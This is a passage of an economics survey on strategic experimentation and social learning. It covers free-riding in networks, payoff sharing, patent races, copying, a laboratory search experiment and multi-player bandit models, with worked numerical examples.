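A better link always helps if the number of explorers stays the same, because more people hear of each success. But it can also lead an explorer to stop. Suppose Anya and Bo have a belief of 0.6 and δ = 0.5. If their link works with probability q just below 2/3, both explore and their total payoff is 0.05. Just above 2/3, only one explores and the total drops to 0.0375. The total returns to 0.05 only when the link is perfect (q = 1).

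The farmer who stops exploring is indifferent at that point, so the fall of 0.0125 is the whole value that this farmer's trial had for the neighbour. Payoffs in larger groups also fall each time one more farmer stops exploring. For 16 farmers, Manso and Pourbabaee plot a sawtooth line in which average payoffs rise with λ between drops, with the largest drop where full exploration ends.

In a large population the drops shrink. One farmer's trial reaches only a handful of contacts, so the total loss when that farmer stops stays limited, and the loss per person tends to zero as the population grows. The drops also become more frequent, and together they cancel the gains between them. Average payoffs therefore rise with λ while everyone explores and then stay flat. With a belief of 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the payoffs per person are:

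| Average contacts λ | In equilibrium | Under the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

Once λ passes 1.6, further links no longer raise the farmers' payoffs, although a planner could still use them to do so. Patience raises the level at which payoffs flatten out. At δ = 0.95, the farmers' payoffs rise with more links until λ reaches about 3.1, then stay at 0.075.

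Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, find a similar "saturation effect" in a model of consumers deciding when to adopt an innovation. In some environments, more opportunities for social learning slow both adoption and learning, and leave consumers no better off and possibly worse off.

### Too many links, or too few

A two-period model cannot show what is lost when news travels slowly, because news arrives only once. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn use continuous time, so their networks can produce too little information or spread it too slowly. They judge a network by the payoff of its worst-off member.

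One of their numerical cases shows both failures. Trying the new technology costs 3 per unit of time. If it is good, successes arrive at random, one per unit of time on average, and each pays 4. The discount rate r, which is higher for less patient agents, is 0.5. A myopic agent explores only if it believes the probability that the technology is good is above 0.75, while a lone forward-looking agent explores until that belief falls to 0.5. Suppose everyone starts with a belief of 0.6. The payoffs below follow from their formulas.

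Myopic agents never explore and get 0. A forward-looking agent alone gets 0.106. In a very large group where everyone sees everyone, each agent gets 0.400. News spreads immediately, but all the agents together explore only as much as one would alone, so the group often abandons a good technology. In an endless line where each agent sees two neighbours, everyone gets 0.409. The line as a whole explores without limit and everyone eventually learns the truth, but news spreads slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

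Neither network reaches the benchmark of 0.600, the most that any network can guarantee its worst-off member in equilibrium at this belief, because nobody would explore if waiting were worth more than that. A very large star, in which many agents see only one hub and the hub sees all of them, reaches the benchmark. Each outer agent explores for a vanishingly short time, and news of any success reaches the others through the hub after a delay, which keeps the outer agents willing to explore.

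For large random networks, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that as links are added, the total information produced never rises, while welfare rises to a single peak and then falls. If the number of neighbours per agent stays fixed as the population grows, welfare rises with that number. Welfare reaches the benchmark when the number of neighbours grows without limit but remains a vanishing share of the population. When neighbours make up a fixed share of the population, welfare falls as that share grows.

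More patient agents can have more neighbours before free-riding stops the group from learning the truth. Let σ* be the delay that would leave an agent just willing to explore now if the truth were certain to come out after that time. Everyone eventually learns the truth as long as the number of neighbours is at most about (1/σ*) times the logarithm of the population. In the example, 1/σ* is 0.72 at a discount rate of 0.5 and 0.87 at a rate of 0.25. For a population of a million, that gives roughly 10 and 12 neighbours each, if the limiting formula is a fair guide at that size.

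These results fit with those of Manso and Pourbabaee. In both models, extra links leave welfare unchanged over a range of densities, because agents are indifferent between exploring and not exploring, which fixes their payoff. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, welfare then falls in very dense networks, where agents see their neighbours' lack of success and become pessimistic before they stop exploring. This pessimism discourages exploration more than the prospect of later news does, but it has no time to arise in the two-period game.

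Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest a test for whether a real network is too dense. If a farmer would still try the crop knowing that some others had already succeeded with it, the network is sparse, and spreading news faster tends to help. If the farmer would wait for the news to arrive, more links may do harm. As evidence of the trade-off, they cite a study of shale gas by Fetter and colleagues (2020), which found that better disclosure of the chemicals firms used led firms to learn more from one another and to innovate less.

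## What if others take part of the payoff as well as the information?

A landlord who takes part of the crop can deter the first explorer as well as the second, unlike a neighbour who only watches. Some forms of payoff sharing deter myopic agents too. When the shares depend on who makes the discovery, payoff sharing can also lead agents to explore too much.

### Keeping a share of the later gain

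Manso and Pourbabaee have no payoff sharing in their two-period model, so the following extension is only an illustration. Suppose Anya explores alone and bears the whole first-period loss, but keeps only a share φ of the later gain K. The rest goes to someone who does not explore. Her expected total from exploring is

(1−δ)[πβ(1+α) − α] + δπβφK,

and she explores when

π > α / (β[(1+α) + DφK]).

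The threshold depends on D, the relative weight Anya puts on the future, and φ, the share she keeps, only through their product Dφ, so halving either has the same effect. With α = β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, D is 9 and her threshold is 0.267 if she keeps all of the later gain. If she keeps half, the threshold rises to 0.381, the same as for a farmer who keeps everything but has a D of 4.5, or a δ of about 0.82. For a myopic farmer D is 0, so the threshold stays at 0.667 whatever the share.

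The joint threshold for Anya and Bo was also 0.381 when each was certain to see the other's result. In that formula, the factor 1 − qβ, the part of a trial's value that remains when the neighbour runs one too, takes the place of φ and also equals one half. The option to free-ride therefore has the same effect in the formula as a smaller share of the gain. The effects on Anya's income are very different, though, because Bo's trial gives her a second chance to find a good seed, while the landlord's share only makes her poorer. If both are present, the two factors multiply, so a farmer who keeps half of the later gain and is certain to see Bo's result has a joint threshold of 0.485.

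### Splitting the harvest itself

A landlord usually takes a share of every good harvest, including the first. Suppose Anya keeps φ of each success and still bears each loss alone. The risky action now pays her φ when it succeeds and −α when it fails, so a myopic Anya explores when

π > α / (β(φ+α)).

If an agent keeps 0.8 of each success, her myopic threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.769. Sharing the payoff deters even an agent who gives the future no weight, because it lowers her expected payoff today.

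A forward-looking Anya also expects less from a seed that has proved good. Her later gain falls from K to βφ − α(1−β), and her threshold is

α / (β[(φ+α) + D(βφ − α(1−β))]).

| Share kept φ | Only the later gain shared, δ = 0.9 | Every success shared, myopic | Every success shared, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
| 0.8 | 0.303 | 0.769 | 0.377 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.857 | 0.522 |
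| 0.5 | 0.381 | 1 | 1 |

If Anya gives up a fifth of each success, her later gain falls by two-fifths, from 0.25 to 0.15, because she still bears the full loss from every failure. At φ = 0.5, even a seed she knows to be good only breaks even, so no amount of patience would make her try it.

The damage comes from the landlord sharing in Anya's successes but not her losses. If the landlord took the same share of both, φ would multiply every term in her calculation and cancel out, so her threshold would not change.

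### When explorers try too much

The landlord gets the same share whoever finds the good seed. But in a research race, the payoff depends on who makes the discovery first, and this can lead agents to explore too much, whereas the usual result is that they explore too little.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) gives a general condition. Each of N agents divides effort between a safe activity and research that may be unable to succeed. If success is possible, a researcher working at full effort achieves it at rate g. Everyone sees everyone else's effort, and the first success ends the game.

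Let s be the safe payoff per unit of time. After the breakthrough the winner's payoff is w per unit of time and each loser's is l, where a one-off prize counts as r times its size and r is the discount rate. Rearranging Wu's formulas, an agent with no one else at work gives up when the belief falls to

r·s / (g(w − s)),

while the group as a whole does best to continue until

r·s / (g[(w − s) + (N−1)(l − s)]).

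The extra term is the effect of a breakthrough on the losers, which an agent ignores if it considers only its own payoff. If losers end up better off than before (l above s), agents free-ride and explore too little. If they end up worse off, agents explore too much, partly because they fear that someone else will win. Wu proves that the equilibrium is efficient only when l equals s, meaning that a breakthrough leaves losers as well off as before. The winner's payoff doesn't affect this condition, because a larger prize makes research more attractive both to the group and to each agent.

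Suppose two researchers have r = 0.5, g = 1 and s = 1, and a breakthrough raises their combined payoff from 2 to 4. Together they should continue until the belief falls to 0.25. A researcher working alone would give up at 0.5 if the two split the 4 equally, and at 0.167 if the winner takes everything. Only a split of 3 to the winner and 1 to the loser makes the individual and joint thresholds equal.

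Patience can determine whether researchers explore too little or too much. Suppose losing permanently cuts a researcher's payoff from 1 to 0.8 but comes with a one-off payment of 2. At a discount rate of 0.2, that payment is worth 0.4 per unit of time, so l is 1.2 and losers gain from a rival's breakthrough. At a discount rate of 0.05, it is worth only 0.1, so l is 0.9 and losers are worse off. Under this contract, impatient researchers would explore too little and patient ones too much.

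Wu proposes correcting the loser's payoff. In one example, nobody knows whether a lake holds fish. The first catch shows everyone that it does, so each fisherman is tempted to stop fishing and wait for news. A betting pool won by whoever catches the first fish can restore the right amount of fishing. In a drug race where losers suffer, the winner should compensate them instead. Such contracts work even when nobody can observe anyone else's effort, but they fail when some agents are better at research than others.

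An earlier paper, *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning* (Besanko and Wu, 2013), compares rival firms with firms that do their research jointly. When a discovery benefits the firms that didn't make it, rivals invest no more than cooperating firms, and sometimes less. When a discovery harms those firms, rivals invest at least as much, and can explore too much in equilibrium.

One agent's success can also make a neighbour's discovery more valuable. In the master's thesis *Coordinating Experimentation*, Ochoa (2017) considers firms, such as makers of hardware and software, whose products are worth more if both succeed. Each firm explores more than it would if its payoff did not depend on the other's success, but still less than would be best for the two together.

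### A patent race between unequal firms

Patents set how much of a discovery's value goes to the winner. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, study two firms pursuing the same breakthrough, such as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Each can use an established method, which succeeds at a known rate g₀, or an innovative one of unknown quality. If the innovative method is good, firm 1 succeeds with it at rate g₁ and firm 2 at rate g₂, both above g₀; if it is bad, it never works. Each firm sees which method the other uses.

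The first success ends the race and gives a share ω of the payoff to the winner and 1−ω to the rival. (Das and Klein write α for this share, but here α is the size of a loss.) At ω = 1/2 there is no patent protection, and at ω = 1 the winner takes everything.

The race ends with the first success, so nobody can use what a success reveals about the innovative method, and firms lack the usual reason to explore below the myopic threshold. A firm on its own, however patient, would switch to the established method when its belief fell to g₀/gᵢ, where the innovative method no longer has the higher current chance of success.

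If the two firms are equally good at using the innovative method, they both switch at this belief. Das and Klein show that switching then is also jointly optimal, for any level of patent protection. Rivalry does no harm here because both methods lead to the same prize, so a firm that gives up on the innovative method can still win it. In Besanko and Wu's model, the safe option is a separate activity with a known income, and a firm that chooses it stops competing for the discovery.

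If firm 1 is better at using the innovative method, the equilibrium matches the joint optimum only without patent protection. Suppose g₀ = 1, g₁ = 4, g₂ = 2 and r = 0.5. The myopic thresholds are 0.25 for firm 1 and 0.5 for firm 2. Joint profits are highest when firm 1 uses its myopic threshold and firm 2 switches much earlier, at a belief of about 0.74.

This is because firm 2's failures make firm 1, the stronger firm, give up on the innovative method sooner. At a belief of 0.5, firm 2 is equally likely to succeed in the next moment with either method, but if it tries the innovative one and fails, both firms become more pessimistic about it. Joint profits are therefore higher if firm 2 leaves the remaining exploration to firm 1, which is better at it.

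With patent protection, firm 2 is less willing to step aside, because it would rather win than see firm 1 win. Its threshold falls as ω rises. Das and Klein find one level of protection at which it behaves exactly as a myopic firm would:

ω = (r + g₀) / (r + 2g₀).

The winner's share is 0.6 in the example. Suppose firm 2 has returned to the established method while firm 1 continues with the innovative one. If firm 1 wins, firm 2 gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If firm 1 never succeeds, firm 2 eventually wins with the established method, and the discounted value of its prize is 0.6 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.4. A success by firm 1 is therefore neutral for firm 2, much as in Wu's condition. Firm 2 has no reason to prolong firm 1's exploration or cut it short, so it compares only its own two success rates.

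More patient firms reach this point with less protection: the formula gives 0.75 at a discount rate of 2 and 0.52 at a rate of 0.1. Patient firms lose less from a delay, so a small advantage for the winner offsets their wish for an early breakthrough.

Das and Klein conclude that this intermediate level of protection also gives the shortest expected time to a breakthrough, because each firm then always uses whichever method currently gives it the higher success rate. This conclusion is false in the numerical example. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives times in units of the average wait for one firm using the established method.

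| Winner's share ω | Firm 2 stops exploring at | Expected time to a breakthrough from a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.317 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.323 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.329 |

The breakthrough comes earliest without protection, though the differences are small. Maximising the current success rate ignores the effect of firm 2's failures on firm 1, which is what makes early switching profitable for the two firms together. A planner who cared only about speed would act like a joint owner with a discount rate close to zero, and would have firm 2 stop at about 0.77. Intermediate protection still makes the weaker firm act myopically, but in this example it does not bring the earliest breakthrough.

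Das and Klein offer their model as one possible explanation for why stronger patents sometimes fail to raise research productivity. They cite Sakakibara and Branstetter (2001), who found no increase in research output after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988. That finding is consistent with their model and with many others.

### Waiting to copy

Firms in a patent race profit from a rival's discovery only through the share the law gives them. In *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation*, Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar let firms copy a rival's discovery, so the copier both uses the explorer's information and takes part of the payoff.

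Two firms each have their own project, which succeeds with probability p. A successful project is worth Π₁ to a firm that uses it alone, and Π₂ to each firm if the other copies it. An innovator that is copied therefore keeps a fraction c = Π₂/Π₁ of the value. Because c is above p, copying a successful project is better than trying one's own. Neither choice can be undone, and both firms can act at any time.

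Exploring first pays pΠ₂, because the rival will copy any success. A firm that waits until its rival has explored can copy a success and try its own project after a failure, which adds (1−p)pΠ₁ to its payoff. The cost of waiting is delay. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each firm explores at a random time, at a constant rate that makes the other indifferent between exploring now and waiting:

rc / (1−p).

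In this model, patience slows exploration. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.7, the first trial comes after 5.7 years on average at a discount rate of 0.1 a year, and after 11.4 years at a rate of 0.05. A patient firm loses less by waiting, so its rival must be slower to explore for the firm to remain indifferent. In the two-period game with Anya and Bo, greater patience instead made farmers more willing to run a first-period trial, because waiting meant giving up that trial altogether.

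The joint optimum never involves delay. When 2c is above 1+p, as it is here, one firm should explore at once, and the other should then copy a success or try its own project after a failure. If Π₁ is 100, this gives a total of 44, while the equilibrium gives 28. The fraction lost, 36 percent, doesn't depend on the discount rate, because more patient firms wait longer but lose less from each year of delay. It can approach one half when p is small. When 2c is below 1+p, both firms should explore at once, and the equilibrium achieves a fraction c of the best total, where c can be close to zero.

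A patent can fix both problems in this model. Acemoglu and colleagues represent it as a fee η that a copier pays to the innovator. In the example, any fee from 40 up to just below 50 works. At a fee of 45, exploring first yields 0.2 × (70 + 45) = 23, while letting the other firm go first yields 0.2 × (70 − 45) + 0.8 × 20 = 21, so each firm would rather explore now than wait for the other. But if one firm is already exploring, the second does better to wait and get 21 than to explore at the same time and get 20. Every equilibrium then has exactly one firm exploring immediately, and the total payoff is 44. If it is better for both firms to explore, a fee high enough to make copying unprofitable gets them both to do so.

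A research subsidy can't do the same when one firm should go first. A subsidy below 50 leaves the equilibrium with delay in place, and a larger one allows an equilibrium in which both firms explore at the same time. The fee works because a firm receives it only when the other firm copies, so it rewards a firm for going first but not for exploring at the same time as the other.

Delay can be useful when firms differ in their chances of success and keep those chances private. In equilibrium, firms with better prospects explore earlier, so delay sorts firms by their prospects. If prospects are spread evenly between 0 and c, and c is above about 0.9, this sorting gives a higher total payoff than ordering a randomly chosen firm to go first. Acemoglu and colleagues find that patents still tend to shorten the delay in this case but usually can't achieve the optimum.

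### Protecting first discoveries in the laboratory

Both patent models assume that firms know the odds and respond to the size of the prize. Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested the effect of protection when people have to learn the odds by searching.

Their 154 participants searched for treasures on a board where 5 percent of the hexagons held one. Treasures lay in clusters of three. The first one found in a cluster paid 320 points. The other two paid 80 each but were easier to find, with a chance of at least one in three on a neighbouring hexagon. Each search cost between 5 and 35 points, drawn at random for each player in each round. Participants saw their rivals' successes but not their failures, and nobody told them the odds.

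Thirty groups of four played four games of 50 rounds each. In half of the groups, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the exclusive right to search around it. In the other half, anyone could search there. Another 34 people played alone.

With full information, protection should encourage the search for first treasures, since the finder also gets the two easy ones. Lampert and colleagues calculated that a player should search for a first treasure at costs up to about 21 with protection and 17.6 without. But protection should slightly slow the search for the remaining treasures, because fewer people can look for them.

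| | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns spent searching for a first treasure | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Share of turns spent searching for a follow-up treasure | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

The fall in follow-up searches was statistically significant, but the difference in first searches was not. Protection therefore did little of what its supporters mainly expect, though it made searching more efficient because players no longer dug for the same treasures.

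Myopia is one possible explanation for the weak response. The exclusive right pays only in later rounds, so a player who ignored the future would search for first treasures equally often with and without it. But such a player would stop at a cost of 16, the expected immediate reward (5 percent of 320), and the median participant was willing to pay about 22 with protection and 19 without. Lampert and colleagues favour another explanation, that people who learn odds from experience give too little weight to rare events. In a further test, they had people play alone and cut the reward for a first treasure from 320 to 260 points, which lowers the immediate payoff as well as the total. As their explanation would predict, this had no significant effect on search either.

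The experiment supports only part of the case that Acemoglu and colleagues make for patents. In their model, the fee makes exploring first more rewarding and keeps the two firms from doing the same thing at the same time. Participants responded little to the larger reward but duplicated less of each other's work. The game did not test the model directly, because players couldn't copy a first treasure and the fixed number of rounds gave them less reason to wait for others.

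## What changes when the future is longer than one period?

Anya and Bo had one chance to explore and one chance to use what they learned. Over a longer horizon, results arrive one by one, and each player can stop, start again or respond to what the others have done. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2004), Keller, Rady and Cripps built the model of this situation that most later work uses. One of their examples is a group of health authorities, each deciding what share of its patients should get a new drug while following the others' results.

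N players play a game that never ends. At every moment, each player splits one unit of a resource, such as land or patients, between the safe action and the risky one. The safe action pays s per unit of time. A good risky action pays lump sums at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time, for an average total of g per unit of time, which is more than s. A bad one never pays anything. The risky action is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and all players see all choices and payoffs. The first lump sum therefore proves to everyone that the risky action is good, and they all take it from then on. Until a lump sum arrives, the belief p that the risky action is good keeps falling, and it falls faster the more the players explore.

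Players discount at rate r, and their thresholds depend on μ = r/λ, the ratio of their impatience to the speed of news. A good action takes 1/λ on average to produce a success. A payoff that far away counts for about 37 percent of an equal payoff now when μ is 1, and about 90 percent when μ is 0.1.

### A larger team acts like a more patient agent

A myopic agent explores when gp is above s, so its threshold is s/g. A forward-looking agent also counts the chance of a success. Exploring costs s − gp per unit of time. Successes arrive at rate pλ, and each raises the agent's income from s to g for good, which is worth (g − s)/r today. A lone agent therefore stops when

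s − gp = p(g − s)/μ.

In a team of N that maximises its total payoff, one player's success raises everyone's income, so the right-hand side is N times as large. Solving for p gives the belief at which the team stops:

μs / ((μ+N)(g−s) + μs).

The ratio 1/μ has the same role as D in the two-period model. Team size and patience enter this formula only through μ/N, so a team of N stops exactly where a single agent with discount rate r/N would. The team learns N times as fast, which has the same effect on the decision as being N times as patient. The team's average payoff per member also equals that single agent's payoff. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) finds that the stopping belief depends on r/N in a broader class of models, including ones in which a success isn't conclusive.

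Suppose s = 1 and g = 2, so the myopic threshold is 0.5. The last column is calculated from Keller and colleagues' formula for the total amount of exploration.

| μ | Team size | Team stops at | Chance of giving up on a good action, starting from a belief of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.083 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.083 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.045 | 7% |

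Ten agents with μ = 1 stop exploring at the same belief as one agent with μ = 0.1, and make the same mistake equally often. A myopic agent would never start exploring at a belief of 0.4, no matter how many others it worked with, because the benefit of a team comes entirely from later payoffs.

### Self-interested players stop where a lone agent would

Now suppose each player counts only their own payoff. Keller and colleagues look for equilibria in which choices depend only on the current belief, which economists call Markov equilibria. In exactly one of these, all players behave alike. In that equilibrium, everyone explores with the whole resource when the belief is high, nobody explores when it is low, and in between each player divides the resource between the two actions. The players need not randomise as Anya and Bo did, because each can explore just enough to leave the others indifferent.

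Exploration ends at the lone agent's threshold, however many players there are. Suppose μ = 1 and the belief has fallen to 0.333. If a player explores a little longer and fails, everyone stops. If the player succeeds, they know that the action is good and have nothing more to learn from the others. In both cases the player gains nothing from the others' future choices, so they face the same decision as a lone agent. Exploration can't end earlier either, because if everyone else stopped at a higher belief, a single player would still gain by continuing alone.

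Ten players therefore explore no more in total than one player would, and they do so more slowly. At a belief of 0.4, each of two players puts 14 percent of the resource into the risky action. Each of ten players puts in 1.5 percent, so the group's total falls from 27 percent of one player's resource to 15 percent. As the belief approaches 0.333, these shares shrink so quickly that the belief never reaches that value.

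The next table gives each player's expected payoff above the safe payoff of 1, again with μ = 1 and a belief of 0.4.

| | Two players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Full cooperation | 0.083 | 0.247 |

Players gain almost nothing here from seeing each other's results, because expecting to see them makes everyone explore less. The equilibrium payoff doesn't depend on the number of players, N, at any belief where players use both actions. Cooperation becomes more valuable with every additional player, so larger groups lose more through free-riding.

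### Taking turns

The players can do better if they don't all behave alike. Suppose each puts the whole resource into one action at a time. Keller and colleagues prove that there is then no equilibrium in which each player uses a fixed threshold and one does all the exploring at low beliefs while the other waits.

Say Anya explores alone just above 0.333 while Bo waits. Everything Bo earns above the safe payoff comes from Anya's exploration, so his gain measures what one player's exploration is worth to him. This gain rises with the belief, and at 0.436 it equals what he would give up by exploring. Above that point, Bo wants to explore whatever Anya does. Anya's payoff is lower because she is the one who explores alone at the lowest beliefs, so between 0.436 and 0.458 she prefers to leave the exploring to Bo. As failures lower the belief from a high starting point, both explore, then only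 Bo, then only Anya, and then nobody.

This is the most unequal equilibrium with a finite number of switches. At a belief of 0.4, Anya's gain over the safe payoff is 0.025, the same as she would get alone, while Bo's is 0.088. Their average gain of 0.056 is twice what each gets in the symmetric equilibrium, because one player always explores at full speed until both stop. Keller and colleagues show that the average rises further when the two share the burden of exploring more evenly by swapping roles more often. More equal payoffs keep both players exploring together down to a lower belief.

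In all these equilibria, exploration still stops at a belief of 0.333, because somebody has to take the last turn, and that player faces a lone agent's problem. Keller and colleagues avoid this by letting the players switch infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, so that nobody has a last one. If Anya skips her turn, the belief doesn't fall far enough for Bo to start his, and she loses the benefit of his exploration. The players can then get as close as they like to the team's stopping belief of 0.25, though too slowly, since only one of them explores at a time. Hörner and colleagues regard these infinite-switching equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short.

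### The encouragement effect

When players keep taking turns forever, Anya explores because her failures lower the belief to the point where Bo's turn begins. In *Strategic Experimentation*, which extended the bandit problem to many players, Bolton and Harris (1999) had found a different reason to explore now so that others will explore later, which they called the encouragement effect. A player explores more because good results will bring others back to the risky action, and their exploration will produce further useful information sooner.

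In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) give two conditions for the effect. A pioneer's exploration must make others more likely to explore in future, and their exploration must be valuable to the pioneer. The second condition fails if one success settles the question. The pioneer can then get the others to explore again only by succeeding, and after a success the pioneer, like Anya in the two-period game, has nothing left to learn. The two-period model rules out the effect even if a success is not conclusive, because a neighbour encouraged by the first result would explore in the last period, too late for anyone to use what they found.

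The effect appears when successes are informative but not conclusive. In Bolton and Harris's model, the risky action pays a continuous stream with random noise (Brownian motion), so the belief moves up and down in tiny steps. In Keller and Rady's 2010 model, successes still arrive one at a time, but a bad action also produces them, only less often, so a success makes the belief jump up but not to certainty. Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov equilibrium of this model, at least one player keeps exploring at beliefs where a lone agent would stop.

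The effect can be small. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players, a discount rate of 1, a safe payoff of 1 and successes worth 1.5 each. A good action succeeds once per unit of time on average, and a bad one a fifth as often. A lone agent stops exploring when the probability that the action is good falls to 0.455, the players in the symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.450, and a planner would continue until 0.270. A success at 0.450 raises the probability to about 0.80, where all five players explore at full speed and the player who had the success can still learn from the others. The prospect of this learning closes only about 3 percent of the gap between the lone agent's stopping point and the planner's.

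In Bolton and Harris's symmetric equilibrium, free-riding also outweighs encouragement as the group grows, because each player's exploration at beliefs below the myopic threshold shrinks towards zero. Encouragement can outweigh free-riding in Li's (2021) *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, where players search an endless range of related technologies. They can always use the best one found so far, but exploration continues from the latest one, which may be worse. The set of options keeps growing, so players never reach a final answer after which others' exploration loses its value. In the symmetric equilibrium, encouragement overcomes free-riding as the group grows only if the players are patient enough and the payoff per player under full cooperation rises fast enough with group size. Even then, the players explore more slowly than a planner would like.

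### Punishing free-riders

In a Markov equilibrium, strategies depend only on the belief and not on who did what, so nobody can respond to a player who stopped contributing. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction and let strategies depend on past choices. In their model, players choose at regular intervals, and they study what happens as the intervals become very short.

In the best equilibria, everyone explores until beliefs fall to some threshold, under the threat that if one player switches to the safe action too early, the others will stop exploring too. If the threat is fully effective, each player's choice decides what the whole group does, so players compare the payoff they give up by exploring with the benefit of everyone's exploration, as the planner would.

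The threat works only if the players would carry it out even after a success. Suppose Bo stops exploring and Anya then has a success. If it raises the belief only slightly, Anya can still prefer to play safe as long as the others do, so the players can carry out the punishment. If it raises the belief enough, she will explore regardless of what Bo did, and he escapes punishment.

How much the players can achieve therefore depends on how news arrives. If payoffs include an informative Brownian component, good news comes in small steps, so the players can get as close as they like to the planner's outcome. If news comes only from successes that are suggestive but not conclusive, the result depends on how far a success raises the belief. Full efficiency is possible when a success at the planner's stopping belief leaves the belief at or below the lone agent's threshold. In the five-player example,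 a success at the planner's stopping belief of 0.270 raises the belief to about 0.65, well above the lone agent's threshold of 0.455. The players can then continue only until the belief falls to 0.399, which is better than the 0.450 of the symmetric equilibrium but far from the planner's outcome.

If one success proves that the risky action is better, punishment cannot lower the stopping belief. After a success everyone takes the risky action forever, and after a failure near the stopping belief everyone was about to quit anyway. But the threat of punishment can still keep all the players exploring at full speed until they reach the lone agent's threshold, instead of slowing down as they approach it. In the earlier example with μ = 1 and a belief of 0.4, this raises each player's gain over the safe payoff from 0.027 to 0.060 with two players and to 0.091 with ten. That is nearly three-quarters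 of the gain from full cooperation with two players, but only a little over a third with ten.

### Keeping results private but letting players talk

Hiding results can help when successes are conclusive, which is also the case where punishment helps least. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) study two players who choose in discrete periods. They first show that free-riding is hard to overcome when results are public. In any Nash equilibrium, whatever the players remember or threaten, the total number of trials of a bad action differs by at most one from the number a lone agent would run. The 2015 published version adds that letting the players coordinate through a mediator doesn't change the belief at which exploration stops.

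In the next version of the model, each player sees what the other does but not how it turns out, and the two can send each other free messages that nobody can verify. Players have no reason to lie. A player who has succeeded already knows the action is good and loses nothing by saying so. A player who falsely announces a success convinces the other to take the risky action forever, and from then on the other's choices reveal nothing. Players can therefore reproduce any equilibrium of the game with public results by telling the truth after every trial, so private results never make things worse.

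Players can often do better by waiting to share their results. Heidhues and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which both players explore for as many periods as a planner would want if the two had to act alike, and only then tell each other whether they have succeeded. If the players start out optimistic enough, this achieves the planner's outcome.

The two-period payoffs with α = β = 0.5 illustrate why. Suppose the farmers can now continue indefinitely, each period counts δ = 0.95 times as much as the one before, and the starting belief is 0.95. The planner would have both farmers explore for four periods, or eight trials in total, if every trial fails. If results were public, six failures would lower the shared belief to 0.23 by the fourth period, and each farmer would then rather wait if the other explored. If results are private, each farmer has seen only their own three failures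 by then and still has a belief of 0.70. This is above the myopic threshold of 0.667, so a fourth trial has a positive immediate expected payoff. The farmers learn more slowly when results are private, so they remain willing to explore for as long as the planner wants.

With a less optimistic starting belief, the farmers need some other reason not to pause. Heidhues and colleagues offer one in which a player who stops early makes the other certain that the risky action is good. The other then takes it forever, so the player who stopped learns nothing more by watching. They concede that readers may find this belief unconvincing, since a player who had succeeded would have no reason to stop. If players accept it, though, the planner's outcome becomes possible from any starting belief, provided the periods are short enough.

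### Private results without talk

Players who can't talk have to infer each other's results from each other's next actions. The 2025 paper on players who take turns showed that this can lead them to explore more than a planner would choose. The revised version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), includes a case simple enough to follow step by step.

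Suppose Anya moves first, with α = β = 0.5, a δ of 0.5 between her turns, and a starting belief of 0.62. A single failure lowers the belief to 0.449, which is below the thresholds at which a lone agent (0.571) and a planner for the two of them (0.475) would stop. With public results, trials would therefore stop after one failure, as the planner would choose.

With private results, Bo sees that Anya explored but not that she failed, so his belief is still 0.62. He knows that her next move will reveal whether she succeeded, which makes his own trial less useful, but exploring is still worthwhile at any belief above about 0.615. He therefore explores too, and if the action is bad they run two trials where the planner wanted one. If the starting belief were 0.65, the planner would want two trials, which is what private results would produce, while public results would produce only one.

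After both trials, Anya could explore again to make Bo think she had succeeded. He would then run another trial, and she could learn from it. Renault and colleagues calculate the belief at which this would be worthwhile, which they call the encouragement cut-off, by weighing the cost of one trial against the chance of learning from two. Here the cut-off is 0.552, and Anya's belief after her failure is only 0.449, so she stops. The motive resembles Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect, but it works through the other player's belief about a past result, so it can arise even when a success is conclusive.

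Renault and colleagues also show that the earlier upper bound for equilibria without randomisation, twice the planner's number of trials, is tight, because in some cases the number comes arbitrarily close to double. The revised paper allows for up to two trials fewer than the planner's number, whereas the 2025 version ruled out any shortfall. In the earlier example with δ = 0.85 and a starting belief of 0.6, where the planner wants three trials, the revised argument implies between two and four trials instead of between three and six.

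These bounds assume that when one player returns to the safe action, the other concludes that all of that player's earlier trials failed. Without that restriction, Renault and colleagues found equilibria with about 2.3 times the planner's number of trials. The bounds also cover only equilibria without randomisation. For some starting beliefs, very patient players have no such equilibrium that satisfies the assumption, unless a good action succeeds almost every time.

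### When players don't discount at all

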